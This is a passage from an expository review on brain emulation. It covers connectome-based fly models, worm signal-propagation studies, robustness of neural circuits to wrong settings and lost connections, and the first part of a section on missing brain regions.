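The researchers compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct. Of these predictions, 106 came from a screen in which the researchers activated one cell type at a time with light and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. Another 4 of the remaining 95 types also caused it. Guessing "no response" every time would have been right for 87% of the types, compared with 95% for the model. Outside the screen, 84% of the model's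 predictions were correct. Some of its correct predictions were new, though. For example, it predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although researchers had thought they signaled attractive tastes, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

The model also stayed accurate despite fairly large errors in its settings. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or 30% stronger, and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 85% and 88%. The main loss was in the response to water, which became much weaker when they weakened the synapses. When they made inhibition 50% weaker or stronger relative to excitation, accuracy was still 88 or 89%.

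In the arithmetic of feedback, a 12% loss of inhibition was enough to cause runaway firing. This model was probably more tolerant because most of its simulated brain was silent. Even strong sugar stimulation made only 455 of its neurons fire, so most of the feedback loops were never active. The model's tolerance is therefore good evidence about short pathways in a quiet brain, but weak evidence about a brain with constant activity throughout.

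### Fifteen known pathways

Before giving their network a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in the living fly is known, using criteria they had written down in advance. They compared each pathway with a rewired control network, in which every neuron keeps the number of its connections and the signs and strengths of its outgoing ones, but has randomly chosen partners. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, lose most of that effect in the control, and match what the living fly does.

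Seven pathways passed. Sugar activated MN9, and bitter taste suppressed the response. Two combinations of visual neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers an escape jump. Two groups of steering neurons activated the legs on one side more than the other, and a grooming command activated mainly the front legs.

Four more pathways gave partial results. The giant fibre failed to activate the motor neuron for the jump, because in a real fly the signal passes mostly through an electrical junction, which the map does not include. The pathway worked when the researchers added a connection by hand to represent the junction. A steering neuron called DNa01 worked properly only when the rest of the network had some background activity, and then only on the left. A command neuron for walking forward reduced leg activity, although the same neuron can also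 make a living fly freeze. A command for walking backward activated leg neurons, but the model could not show which way the legs would move. The remaining four pathways failed.

Whether a pathway activated its target depended largely on the share of the target's input it supplied. Pathways that supplied at least 2% activated their targets if the researchers drove them hard enough, and those that supplied 0.03% or less did not. The boundary is only approximate, because few pathways fell between these figures. The hand-made connection from the giant fibre had to supply nearly 8% before it worked.

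Some of the passes are also weaker than they look. Driving the steering neuron DNa02 on one side made the leg neurons on that side more active, which met the criterion. But in the simulated body, more activity means longer steps on that side, so the fly would turn away from it, whereas a living fly turns towards it. When every neuron had a low background rate of 2 spikes a second, driving DNa02 instead made the leg neurons on its own side less active, as it does in a living fly, but the effect narrowly missed the threshold for a pass.

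The same background activity weakened the response to sugar until it no longer passed the test. The response was already fragile, since it needed sugar neurons to fire 200 times a second, while 100 had been enough in Shiu and colleagues' simulation with the same settings. The new map may contain fewer of the relevant synapses, because the software used to make it is known to miss some kinds.

### Finding food in nine arenas

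For the body, Minnick and colleagues used NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly. They placed 32 odour sources in nine arenas, most of which had walls in the way, and ran 20 simulated flies through each arena with different random inputs.

| Condition | Sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired control | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11%) |
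| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The mushroom body is the part of an insect's brain that learns about odours. Without it, the simulated fly still walked and avoided walls but hardly ever approached an odour. A random lesion of the same size did much less harm. For comparison, a simple program that knew where every odour source was, but stopped when it hit a wall, reached 29.

In another test, the researchers recorded the leg commands from every run and replayed them from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees, with the senses disconnected. Flies replaying these commands reached 2% of an arena's sources on average, while flies with working senses reached 94% from the same rotated start. A memorised sequence of steps therefore could not explain the result, and the fly had to keep responding to where it was.

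*The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes behaviour as the product of two feedback loops, one between the nervous system and the body and another between the body and its surroundings. The replay test supports that view but does not show which part of these loops determines where the body goes.

### Where the steering came from

Two rules written by the researchers connect the network to the body. The input rule converts smells and approaching objects into firing in the sensory neurons. Every 50 milliseconds, the output rule converts the network's activity into movement. NeuroMechFly's own controller coordinates the legs, and the network's motor neurons only adjust the size of each leg's steps.

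The odour part of the output rule bypasses the brain and compares the strength of the smell on the two sides of the fly's head using numbers taken directly from the simulated arena. It then shortens the steps on one side accordingly. A difference of about 0.3% is enough for almost the full effect. The network supplies one number, which the researchers call valence, that determines how strongly the fly turns and whether it turns towards the smell or away from it. They calculate valence by subtracting the spikes of the mushroom body output neurons that promote avoidance from the spikes of those that promote approach.

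When valence *v* is positive and the odour is clearly stronger on one side, the rule multiplies the steps on that side by 1 − 0.8*v* or 0.3, whichever is larger. The intact fly's valence was about 1.41, so those steps shrank to 30% of their normal size and the fly turned sharply towards the odour. In the rewired control, valence was 0.11, so the steps shrank only to 91%.

The number hardly changed while the intact fly looked for food. In all 180 runs, the average output of the mushroom body stayed between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes every 50 milliseconds. The researchers could therefore remove the mushroom body and fix valence at a constant 1.44. With this change, the fly reached all three sources in a test arena in every run. The rewired control, with valence fixed at the same value, reached an average of 2.55 of the three. An intact fly with valence fixed at zero walked normally but reached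 none.

The comparison of 95% with 18% shows that, in the measured wiring, smell neurons strongly activate the mushroom body through several layers of connections, with more output favouring approach than avoidance. Wiring with random partners mostly loses that signal. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

Even this comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because the researchers chose the scale for valence from the intact network's output and then used it for the rewired control. A scale suited to the control's weaker output might have let it do considerably better, as it did when they fixed the number for it.

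A test with every turning rule switched off gives better evidence that the wiring itself can steer. Driving DNa01 on the left for two seconds turned the body 116 degrees to the left, and driving it on the right turned the body 150 degrees to the right, as in the living animal. In the rewired control, the body turned left both times. But the correctly wired network steered the right way only when the smell neurons supplied some background activity. When the network was otherwise silent, driving the left neuron turned the body 219 degrees to the right. A copy with the correct connections could therefore steer the wrong way if the rest of its brain were too quiet.

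### A mushroom body that would not switch off

In a living fly, a smell activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. Different smells activate different small groups, so the fly can learn about one smell without changing its response to others. When Minnick and colleagues first ran the model, a smell activated about 68% of the Kenyon cells. Two unrelated smells shared 90% of their most active cells, so the mushroom body could hardly distinguish them.

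The network stayed quiet if it started silent, but a low rate of input from the smell neurons switched it on, and about 67% of the Kenyon cells kept firing after the input stopped. This real connectome therefore has the two steady states, silent and active, that simple feedback models allow. The problem was localised, though, and leg motor neurons fired at moderate rates while the body kept walking.

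The source was a loop in the antennal lobe, the first part of the fly's brain to process smells. Neurons that carry odour signals onwards excite a group of local neurons, which excite them in return. In a living fly, much of the excitation from these local neurons passes through electrical junctions, and the chemical component seems modest. The model has no electrical junctions and gives every chemical synapse full strength.

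To bring the activity down, the researchers multiplied the output of 105 local neurons by 0.15. About 6% of the Kenyon cells then responded to a typical smell, and the activity fell again when the input stopped. They had fixed the rule for choosing the multiplier in advance, so they were not simply searching for good behaviour. But they could set a target only because others had recorded from the Kenyon cells of living flies, since the connectome did not contain that information.

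Another error involved APL, a pair of large neurons that normally inhibit the Kenyon cells and keep their activity sparse. The software misidentified their transmitter as acetylcholine, so in the model they excited the Kenyon cells instead. The connectome's annotations list the correct transmitter, but the researchers kept the prediction to test the automatic reading without correcting cells one at a time. When they corrected the sign in a separate test, the active share of Kenyon cells fell from 68% to 42%, so the error caused only part of the excess activity.

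The fly that found 95% of the odour sources had these faults, with neither the correction to APL nor the reduced local connections. Its mushroom body was active whether or not there was a smell, which was enough because the output rule required only a large positive number. Someone who watched the fly walk around a wall to its food could easily conclude that its brain was working properly.

### Learning to avoid a smell

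Minnick and colleagues used the version with weakened local connections only in some of their tests, including part of the learning experiment. In flies, dopamine can weaken the synapses between Kenyon cells and certain output neurons that promote approach. The researchers added this form of learning to their model. If a Kenyon cell had fired recently while a reinforcement signal was on, its synapses onto those output neurons became weaker. The researchers switched the signal on themselves instead of taking it from the model's own dopamine neurons.

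Training changed the valence of the original version from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies had approached the smell before training, and none reached it afterwards. But the same happened to flies that received the reinforcement without the smell, so the flies had not learned to associate the two. Their Kenyon cells were active even without the smell, so the synapses weakened regardless of what the flies were smelling.

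In the corrected version, as expected, none of 20 flies reached the source after training with the smell and reinforcement together, while all 20 still reached it after reinforcement alone. A local error in excitation had removed the model's ability to learn which smell was bad but had barely affected its apparent success at finding food.

The reversal also depended on how the researchers calculated valence. When they summed all the mushroom body's output instead of subtracting avoidance from approach, 19 of 20 trained flies still reached the smell. The subtraction has good support from experiments on living flies, but it is one more piece of biological knowledge that the researchers supplied from outside the connectome.

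### Eon's embodied fly

A more famous simulated fly appeared in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then began to eat. Andregg (2026) said in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company had "uploaded" the animal and that it had "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that were correct. Those predictions mostly concerned which neurons respond to a stimulus or trigger feeding, so that share does not measure how accurately an embodied fly behaves.

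Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more careful account two days later. Shiu and colleagues' brain model runs alongside NeuroMechFly, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The team set by hand how strongly each sensory event activates the brain and how strongly a few output neurons affect the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons, and the resulting activity starts a grooming routine. The walking controller had already been trained to imitate real flies. The team describes the visual activity as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. They also say that hunger, learning and other internal states are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour.

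Other researchers were critical. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu of Eon concedes that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and might be better described as an embodied model.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) made a similar point by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body through a trained network, and the body walked like a fly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) trained a controller with the fly's own connectome as its architecture, but training makes it harder to tell what the wiring contributed.

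Minnick and colleagues' study is much more informative than Eon's demonstration because it includes a rewired control and a test that replaces the brain's contribution with a constant. Eon's fly does more things on video, but without such comparisons we cannot tell how many of them depend on the brain model.

### The worm that nobody has fully reproduced

The fly's successes are surprising given how hard it has been to emulate *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, Bossard and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, which connects a simulated worm brain, body and environment in a closed loop. Its brain contains 136 neurons that deal with sensation and movement, fewer than half of the total. The MIT researcher Davy Deng says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that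 the failure to emulate the worm's brain activity shows that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

Direct evidence for this view comes from Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head, and compared the results with a simulation based on the worm's anatomy.

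Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but it predicted the sizes of the responses very badly. Its R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to match their measurements, the fit improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably not the only problem.

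The anatomy predicts the responses poorly partly because neurons also signal to cells they have no synapses with, by releasing chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid. In mutant worms that lack one of the main mechanisms for this signaling, the anatomy predicted the responses somewhat better, though still poorly. Some of these chemical effects took less than a second, so they are not all slow changes of mood that an emulation could safely omit.

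The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether particular neurons in well-understood circuits would respond, while Randi and colleagues asked how strongly thousands of arbitrary pairs of neurons affect one another. A model's predictions can be accurate on the first question and badly wrong on the second. The worms were also immobilised, and might have responded differently while moving. Even so, the comparison suggests that the fly models look better partly because researchers tested them on circuits where a few strong connections largely determine the response.

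### Is the fly pursuing a goal?

Minnick and colleagues' fly passes the easier tests of agency. It reached odour sources from different positions, corrected its course as it moved and found its way around walls. After reaching one source, it nearly always went on to another. By these standards it is coherent, which is more than one might expect from a brain copy with no chemistry, identical neurons and a mushroom body that did not switch off.

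But the behaviour is better described as a reflex than as the pursuit of a goal. The fly turns towards whichever side smells stronger, much as a thermostat responds to a difference in temperature. If the experimenters removed the smell halfway through a run, the odour rule would have nothing to compare, so it would no longer steer the fly towards where the smell had been. None of the tests required the fly to remember a destination or choose between routes.

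The learning experiment doesn't change this conclusion. Minnick and colleagues use "devaluation" to mean how much less closely a fly approaches the source after training. The devaluation test for rats is different because the rats have to combine two facts they learned separately. In the simulated fly, training directly weakens the connections that make it approach the smell, so the fly doesn't need to know what approaching would achieve. A real outcome devaluation test would require a fly that can learn which action produces which food, which this model cannot do.

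Living flies have brain circuits that track direction and steer towards a chosen heading, so none of this shows that they lack goals. The model includes the neurons in those circuits, but testing whether the circuits still work without the missing chemistry and background activity would require giving the model more than a smell to steer by.

### What carries over to a human copy

The fly model is evidence against the view that any emulation without exact settings would be inert or incoherent. Connection counts and predicted signs were enough to produce several useful responses, even with the same equations for every cell. If the first human emulations had equally good maps, some basic reflexes might work surprisingly early.

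The successful fly pathways are mostly short and much the same in every fly, unlike those behind more complicated human abilities. Sugar-sensing neurons reach MN9 through 38 relay neurons, and the signal from a smell reaches the leg motor neurons in 24 milliseconds. Planning a journey or deceiving a guard would take a human brain much longer. Activity would pass repeatedly through connections shaped by the person's experience, giving small errors many more opportunities to accumulate.

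The fly model's worst failure may therefore be a better guide to a human copy than its successes. The model failed where groups of neurons excite one another, and the human cortex is full of such loops. The researchers could fix the problem because they knew which neurons were involved and how active the Kenyon cells should have been. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) expect that, for the foreseeable future, researchers will be able to map ever-larger brains but record from only a limited share of their individual cells. The builders of a human emulation might therefore have an excellent wiring diagram and still not know which loops to dampen.

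## Wrong settings, noise and missing connections spread through the network

Errors in a copy's settings and connections sometimes cancel out and sometimes compound. A large error can be harmless if the network can compensate for it, but a small one can do severe damage if it affects the whole network in the same way or if the network was already close to failing.

### Many settings, one rhythm

Biologists have studied this problem most closely in a group of neurons that moves food through the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed, repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modeled this rhythm with a pacemaker cell and two follower cells, named LP and PY. Seven inhibitory synapses connect the three cells.

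The researchers gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost takes over the receiving cell. They also made five or six versions of each cell, with different amounts of the ion channels that carry current through its membrane. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then kept only those in which 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, fell within the range they had recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included every combination of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was weak in nearly all of them, as it is in living animals.

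An emulation can apparently behave correctly without matching the original's settings. Settings also differ between healthy animals. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* reports that any given setting varies two- to sixfold between crabs.

But about 98 in 100 of these circuits still failed, even though Prinz and colleagues had chosen the cells for their realistic behaviour from a database of almost 1.7 million. The circuits also had to work in only one condition, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer might pass if they had to work under various neuromodulators too. In a critical reply, *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how real circuits are built.

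*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) tested how far working settings can drift before the rhythm fails. The researchers built 100 working versions of a similar model and changed their settings at random. In every version, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels. In one version, for example, they varied two settings at a time between zero and twice their starting values. The rhythm survived in 49 to 58% of the combinations when both settings were for channels, and in 62 to 94% when both were for synapses.

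If this holds for other circuits, it is a problem for emulation, because a connectome contains a lot of information about synapses and very little about channels. It may not hold in the cortex, though. All the synapses in this model are inhibitory, and Fournier and colleagues think synapses might matter more in a circuit dominated by excitation.

Larger networks can tolerate moderate errors too. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (Liew, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the whole fly brain in which many visual neurons responded best to bars at a particular angle. Random changes of up to 10% in the model's settings hardly affected the neurons' preferred angles. Changes of up to 50% noticeably degraded their tuning, but the network's activity neither stopped nor grew out of control. This fits Shiu and colleagues' finding that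 their fly model stayed mostly accurate when every synapse was 30% too weak or too strong.

### Why a typical neuron may not work

The obvious way to fill in a missing setting, using the typical value for that kind of cell, can produce a neuron that behaves wrongly. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) simulated 2,000 versions of a crab neuron with random amounts of five kinds of ion channel. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike in each burst, but a neuron built with the average settings of those 164 fired three.

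The failure comes mainly from two of the channels. Sodium channels start a spike, and a type of potassium channel ends it and lets the cell fire again. A cell needs plenty of both to fire a second spike in the same burst, so the cells that fire only one are low in sodium channels, potassium channels, or both. On a graph with sodium on the horizontal axis and potassium on the vertical axis, these cells form an L along the left and bottom edges.

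One single-spike cell had a sodium value of 400 and a potassium value of 20, and another had 50 and 100. The midpoint between them, 225 and 60, lies in the empty part of the graph. Golowasch and colleagues happened to simulate a cell with almost exactly these values, though it differed in its other channels, and it fired two spikes per burst.

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the average of any set of points in a convex region is also in the region. An L-shaped region is not convex, so the average of points in it can fall outside. In the same study, however, averaging worked for the cells that fired two or more spikes per burst.

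Adding natural variation around the average helps only modestly. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more cells from the area around the average, using the spread and correlations of the original 164. Only 28% of them fired single spikes, because those statistics did not capture the rule that at least one of the two channels had to be scarce.

Builders who give every cell of one type that type's average settings might therefore create cells that behave like none of the cells anyone measured. They would repeat the mistake in every cell of that type, so the errors would not cancel. Copying all the values from one real cell might be safer, because those values worked together in that cell. The fly models gave every neuron the same settings and still produced reflexes, but their neurons are too simple to fire in bursts by themselves, so the models could not have failed in this way.

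### How living neurons retune themselves

Living neurons do not need exactly the right settings, because they keep adjusting them, a process biologists call homeostatic plasticity. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked inhibition in cultures of rat cortex, which made the neurons fire much more. Over two days the excitatory synapses weakened and firing fell back almost to its earlier rate. When the researchers silenced the cultures, the synapses grew stronger. A neuron's synapses all changed by about the same factor, so the strong ones stayed stronger than the weak ones.

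In the pyloric circuit, homeostatic mechanisms can restore the order in which neurons fire as well as their firing rates. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (Stolting and Beer, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cut the circuit off from the rest of the nervous system. The rhythm stops, then returns over several days, sometimes after several false starts, and the neurons again burst in the right order. This is puzzling because each neuron seems to monitor only its own activity, probably through the calcium that enters when it fires. Its average activity would be the same whether it fired before or after its neighbours.

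Stolting and Beer used an evolutionary search to create many model circuits with the right rhythm. They let two of the three neurons in each circuit adjust their own excitability, which rose when a neuron's recent activity was too low and fell when it was too high. They then ran a second search for the activity targets that would best restore each circuit after a disturbance.

Some circuits recovered with the right targets, while others could not recover fully with any. This depended on which settings the adjustments could reach. In the circuits that recovered, the reachable settings that produced the right order had average activity levels that settings with the wrong order never had. In the other circuits, settings with right and wrong orders could have the same averages, so the adjustments could stop at a setting that produced a wrong order.

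The builders of an emulation could add a similar rule so that the copy adjusts its own settings. This might correct silence or runaway activity, but the builders would need a target for every kind of cell. Even if every neuron reached its target, the circuit could still do the wrong thing.

### A rhythm that holds until it crashes

A working circuit can also be much closer to failure than it looks. Crabs are cold-blooded, so warm water speeds up all their ion channels, though not all by the same amount. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* explains that over a wide range of temperatures, the pyloric rhythm gets faster as the animal warms, while the relative timing of its bursts stays the same. Above about 23°C, the rhythm often stops, and it starts again when the circuit cools.

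In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the pacemaker neurons of 14 crabs and warmed them to 31°C. Seven of the pacemakers crashed, four levelled off or slowed down, and three kept speeding up. Some crashed gradually, with oscillations that shrank until they disappeared. Others went straight from full oscillations to silence, and one, held at 35°C, kept switching between the two. The share of each cycle that the neurons spent bursting stayed constant until the crash, so it could not be used to predict the crash.

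Rinberg and colleagues reproduced much of this in a simple model. When warming increased all the currents and speeds by the same factor, the model oscillated faster but never stopped. When warming sped up the opening of channels more than it increased the currents, the oscillations stopped above a critical temperature. So an error that affects everything equally may change only the pace of a circuit, while unequal errors can stop its rhythm once they are large enough.

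Models that behaved very similarly at 11°C behaved very differently at high temperatures, as the crabs had. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls differences in settings "cryptic" when a normal rhythm hides them. These hidden differences can also show up when a single component is missing. *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response* reports that blocking one type of channel affected some crabs quite differently from others, probably because some relied more on that channel.

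An emulation would not overheat in this sense, but strong stimuli or changes in simulated chemistry could shift many of its settings at once. It might match the original in ordinary tests but fail in conditions the original would have handled easily. Leaving the same channel out of two people's emulations might disable one but hardly affect the other.

### Losing connections from a memory

Missing connections also raise the question of how much warning there is before a failure. A system degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually as it loses parts. The standard example from neuroscience is John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory. It has *N* neurons, each on (+1) or off (−1), and stores *P* random patterns of these states. To set the connection between two neurons, one counts the patterns in which they match, subtracts the number in which they differ, and divides by *N*, so each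 connection holds a little information about every pattern.

To recall a memory, the network starts in a state close to it. Each neuron adds up its inputs and turns on if the total is positive, or off if it is negative. The part of each connection that comes from the right memory pushes the neuron towards its correct state, and the parts that come from other memories push it at random. Let *a* be the load, P/N, and suppose that a random fraction *c* of the connections survives. Each neuron then has cN inputs, and

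signal = cN × 1/N = c

noise = √(cN × P)/N = √(ca)

signal-to-noise ratio = c/√(ca) = √(c/a)

Deleting connections reduces both the signal and the noise, so losing half of them lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only 29%. A neuron ends up in the wrong state when the noise opposes the signal and exceeds it. The table shows how often this happens at a load of 0.05, for example 500 memories in 10,000 neurons.

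| Connections kept | Signal-to-noise ratio | Neurons wrong after one update | Neurons wrong once the network settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 1 in 260,000 | About the same |
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.3% | Memory lost |

The last two columns differ because a neuron in the wrong state sends wrong signals to the others. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out where this process ends in the mid-1980s, and Sompolinsky extended the theory to networks with missing connections. If the signal from a perfect copy of the memory counts as 1, the variance of the noise starts at a/c and settles at

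a/(1 − C)² + a(1 − c)/c

When few neurons are near their tipping point, *C* is close to zero and the formula again gives a/c. More noise brings more neurons near their tipping point, which raises *C* and adds further noise. At a load of 0.05, this feedback becomes unstoppable once fewer than about 23% of the connections remain, and the network drifts away from the memory altogether. Just above that threshold, roughly 5% of the neurons are wrong.

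A network can therefore degrade gracefully and then fail suddenly, with little sign of trouble beforehand. A network that has lost 75% of its connections still recalls its memories almost perfectly, but it fails if it loses another 5%. The point of failure depends on the load. At a load of 0.1, the network fails after losing about 38% of its connections, and above about 0.138 it fails even with all of them intact. Nobody knows what load would correspond to a human memory, or how well such a simple model describes one.

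Homeostatic plasticity would not prevent this failure. If the surviving connections all became five times stronger, the signal and the noise would both grow fivefold, so their ratio would stay the same. The neurons could return to their normal activity without recovering the information they had stored.

The damage also depends on which connections are lost. At a load of 0.05, losing the weakest half leaves a ratio of 4.3, nearly as good as the full network, because weak connections hold little of the memory. Losing the strongest half leaves a ratio of 1.2, well below the level where recall collapses.

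### Random losses and the loss of hubs

Hopfield's network has no especially important neurons, but some regions of the brain, called hubs, have many more connections than others. Researchers have tested what happens to maps of the human brain when they delete these hubs. In 2006 Sophie Achard and colleagues built a network of 90 regions by linking those whose activity rose and fell together in brain scans. When regions were deleted at random, it held up about as well as a network dominated by a few enormous hubs. It held up better than that network when the best-connected regions of each were deleted.

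Hubs still matter. In 2009 Jeffrey Alstott and colleagues deleted patches from a map of the physical connections between 998 patches of the brain's surface. The map broke into separate pieces much sooner when they deleted the best-connected patches first than when they chose patches at random. In their simulations of brain activity, damage near the midline disturbed coordination between distant regions much more widely than damage to the areas that first receive sensory signals. In 2011 Martijn van den Heuvel and Olaf Sporns identified 12 hubs with unusually dense connections to one another. Damage to those connections reduced the network's efficiency, a measure based on the lengths of its shortest paths, more than the same amount of random damage did.

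These studies are only indirect evidence about behaviour. Like a randomly wired network, a map can stay connected and have short paths without computing anything useful.

Liew and colleagues' simulation comes a little closer, because they could check whether neurons stayed tuned to bars at particular angles. When they silenced a class of visual neurons called Mi, only 2.4% of the tuned neurons in one layer and 3.9% in another kept their tuning. When they silenced another class, Tm, 90.7% kept it in the first layer and 10.4% in the second. They don't report what happens when the same number of neurons is removed at random, so some of the difference between the classes could come from their sizes. But the network clearly had no good substitute for the Mi neurons.

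### Deleting connections from an escaping fly

In *From Connection Loss to Collision*, Gao (2026) tested whether a simulated fly brain with missing connections could still control an escape. The study used Shiu and colleagues' brain model, with 138,639 neurons and about 15 million connections, in a closed loop with a very simple body. A pursuer started 25 centimetres away, 30 degrees to the left or right, and moved towards the fly at 0.3 metres a second. As it got closer, it activated 314 visual neurons that detect approaching objects. The program read the response from eight neurons that carry commands out of the brain.

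When those eight neurons fire strongly enough, the fly commits to an escape, and a quarter of a second later it dashes in a straight line for 450 milliseconds. Outside the dash, the same neurons steer the fly. Gao tried two steering rules. Under a proportional rule, a stronger signal produces a faster turn. Under a relay rule, the fly always turns at full speed, and the signal determines only the direction. The fly fails if the pursuer comes within 5 centimetres during a one-second run.

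Gao randomly deleted 0%, 25% or 50% of the connections and repeated each test with the same random inputs. The visual neurons' preferred directions were assumptions, so Gao tried three versions of them and recalibrated the controller for each. There were 576 runs in total.

| Connections deleted | Collisions, proportional steering | Collisions, relay steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
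| 25% | 2 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| 50% | 14 of 96 | 1 of 96 |

The table adds up the results from the three versions, which Gao analysed separately. Eleven of the 14 collisions in the last row came from 48 runs of one version, and the difference between the steering rules was clear only in that version.

With half of its connections gone, the brain still triggered an escape in every run, though 58 to 80 milliseconds late on average. The decline looks gradual, at least up to 50% loss. The relay rule may have done better because damage usually weakened the steering signal without reversing it. But healthy flies under that rule also passed the pursuer at a greater distance, typically 41 millimetres compared with 33 in the main version, so they could tolerate a larger error.

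The damage was hard to detect in advance. During the first 400 milliseconds under proportional steering, overall activity was typically only 2 to 4% lower in brains that had lost half their connections. Gao also tried to predict collisions from weak firing in the eight command neurons, but the main version of this method correctly predicted 2 of 13 collisions and gave false alarms in 51 of 275 safe runs.

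The collision counts depend heavily on when the run ends. Nine of the 11 collisions in the main version happened in the last tenth of a second, after the dash, when the fly had slowed to a walk and its steering signal had disappeared. A longer run might have had many more. The program's estimate of the pursuer's direction was also typically off by about 66 degrees, and the dash was scripted. Gao did not include a rewired control, so it is unclear how much of the successful escape depended on the fly's particular wiring. The results suggest that a brief reflex can survive the random loss of half the brain's connections when the program supplies most of the action, but Gao says they do not establish how much damage a living fly could tolerate.

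### Are reconstruction errors random?

Gao's deletions were independent of one another, which is probably the least damaging way to lose half of a brain's connections. Linssen and Koene argue that even rare omissions could be "cumulatively significant", depending on how they are distributed and how robustly the network stores information, but they give no measurements of either.

If reconstruction software mostly misses the smallest synapses, and these are also the weakest, the memory example suggests that an emulation could lose many of them without much effect. If the software missed scattered strong connections too, the network would tend to degrade gradually, provided that it wasn't already near the point where a little more damage would make it fail abruptly.

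Other errors are systematic, such as the electrical junctions missing from the fly map and the wrong transmitter assigned to its APL neurons. Similarly, a wrong typical value for a cell type affects every cell of that type. Errors like these are the most likely to cause a sudden failure because they all push the network in the same direction.

Random mistakes in the images can also produce a systematic error in the network. An axon is the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals. If the tracing software loses an axon at one point, it also loses every synapse beyond that point. If breaks occur at random, once per 10 millimetres of fibre on average, and nobody repairs them, the chance of correctly tracing a connection *d* millimetres along the fibre is e^(−d/10).

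| Length of fibre | Connections correctly traced |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 90% |
| 10 mm | 37% |
| 50 mm | 0.7% |

The rate is invented, but any constant rate of unrepaired breaks damages the longest connections most. An emulation with this fault would keep most of its local circuits but lose nearly all communication between distant regions. Each region might look healthy when tested alone. Turning up the gain would not help, because almost no long-distance signal would be left to amplify.

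## Missing brain regions: loss of initiative, loss of planning and what survives

An emulation can lack whole regions as well as connections. Strokes, tumours and surgery can also destroy or remove brain regions in people, and the amount of tissue lost is a poor guide to what a person can still do. Some adults reason and converse normally with half a brain, while others who have lost well under 1% of theirs sit in one place all day.

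Brain damage can also separate abilities that usually go together. Some people may solve the problems they are given but never start anything unasked, while others may start many things but be unable to organize them into a day's work. An emulation with the wrong part missing could have the same gaps, so it might do very well on an intelligence test and still be poor at pursuing goals.

### People who can act but rarely start

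People with akinetic mutism are awake, and their eyes may follow someone across the room, but they hardly speak or move, though paralysis is not the cause. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* describes a patient with the condition who had none of the movement problems that usually follow damage to the globus pallidus.

A related condition, auto-activation deficit, shows more clearly what is missing. In 1984 the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three people who developed it after toxic damage to the brain. They had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving, but did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. Laplane and Bruno Dubois later wrote about a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move.

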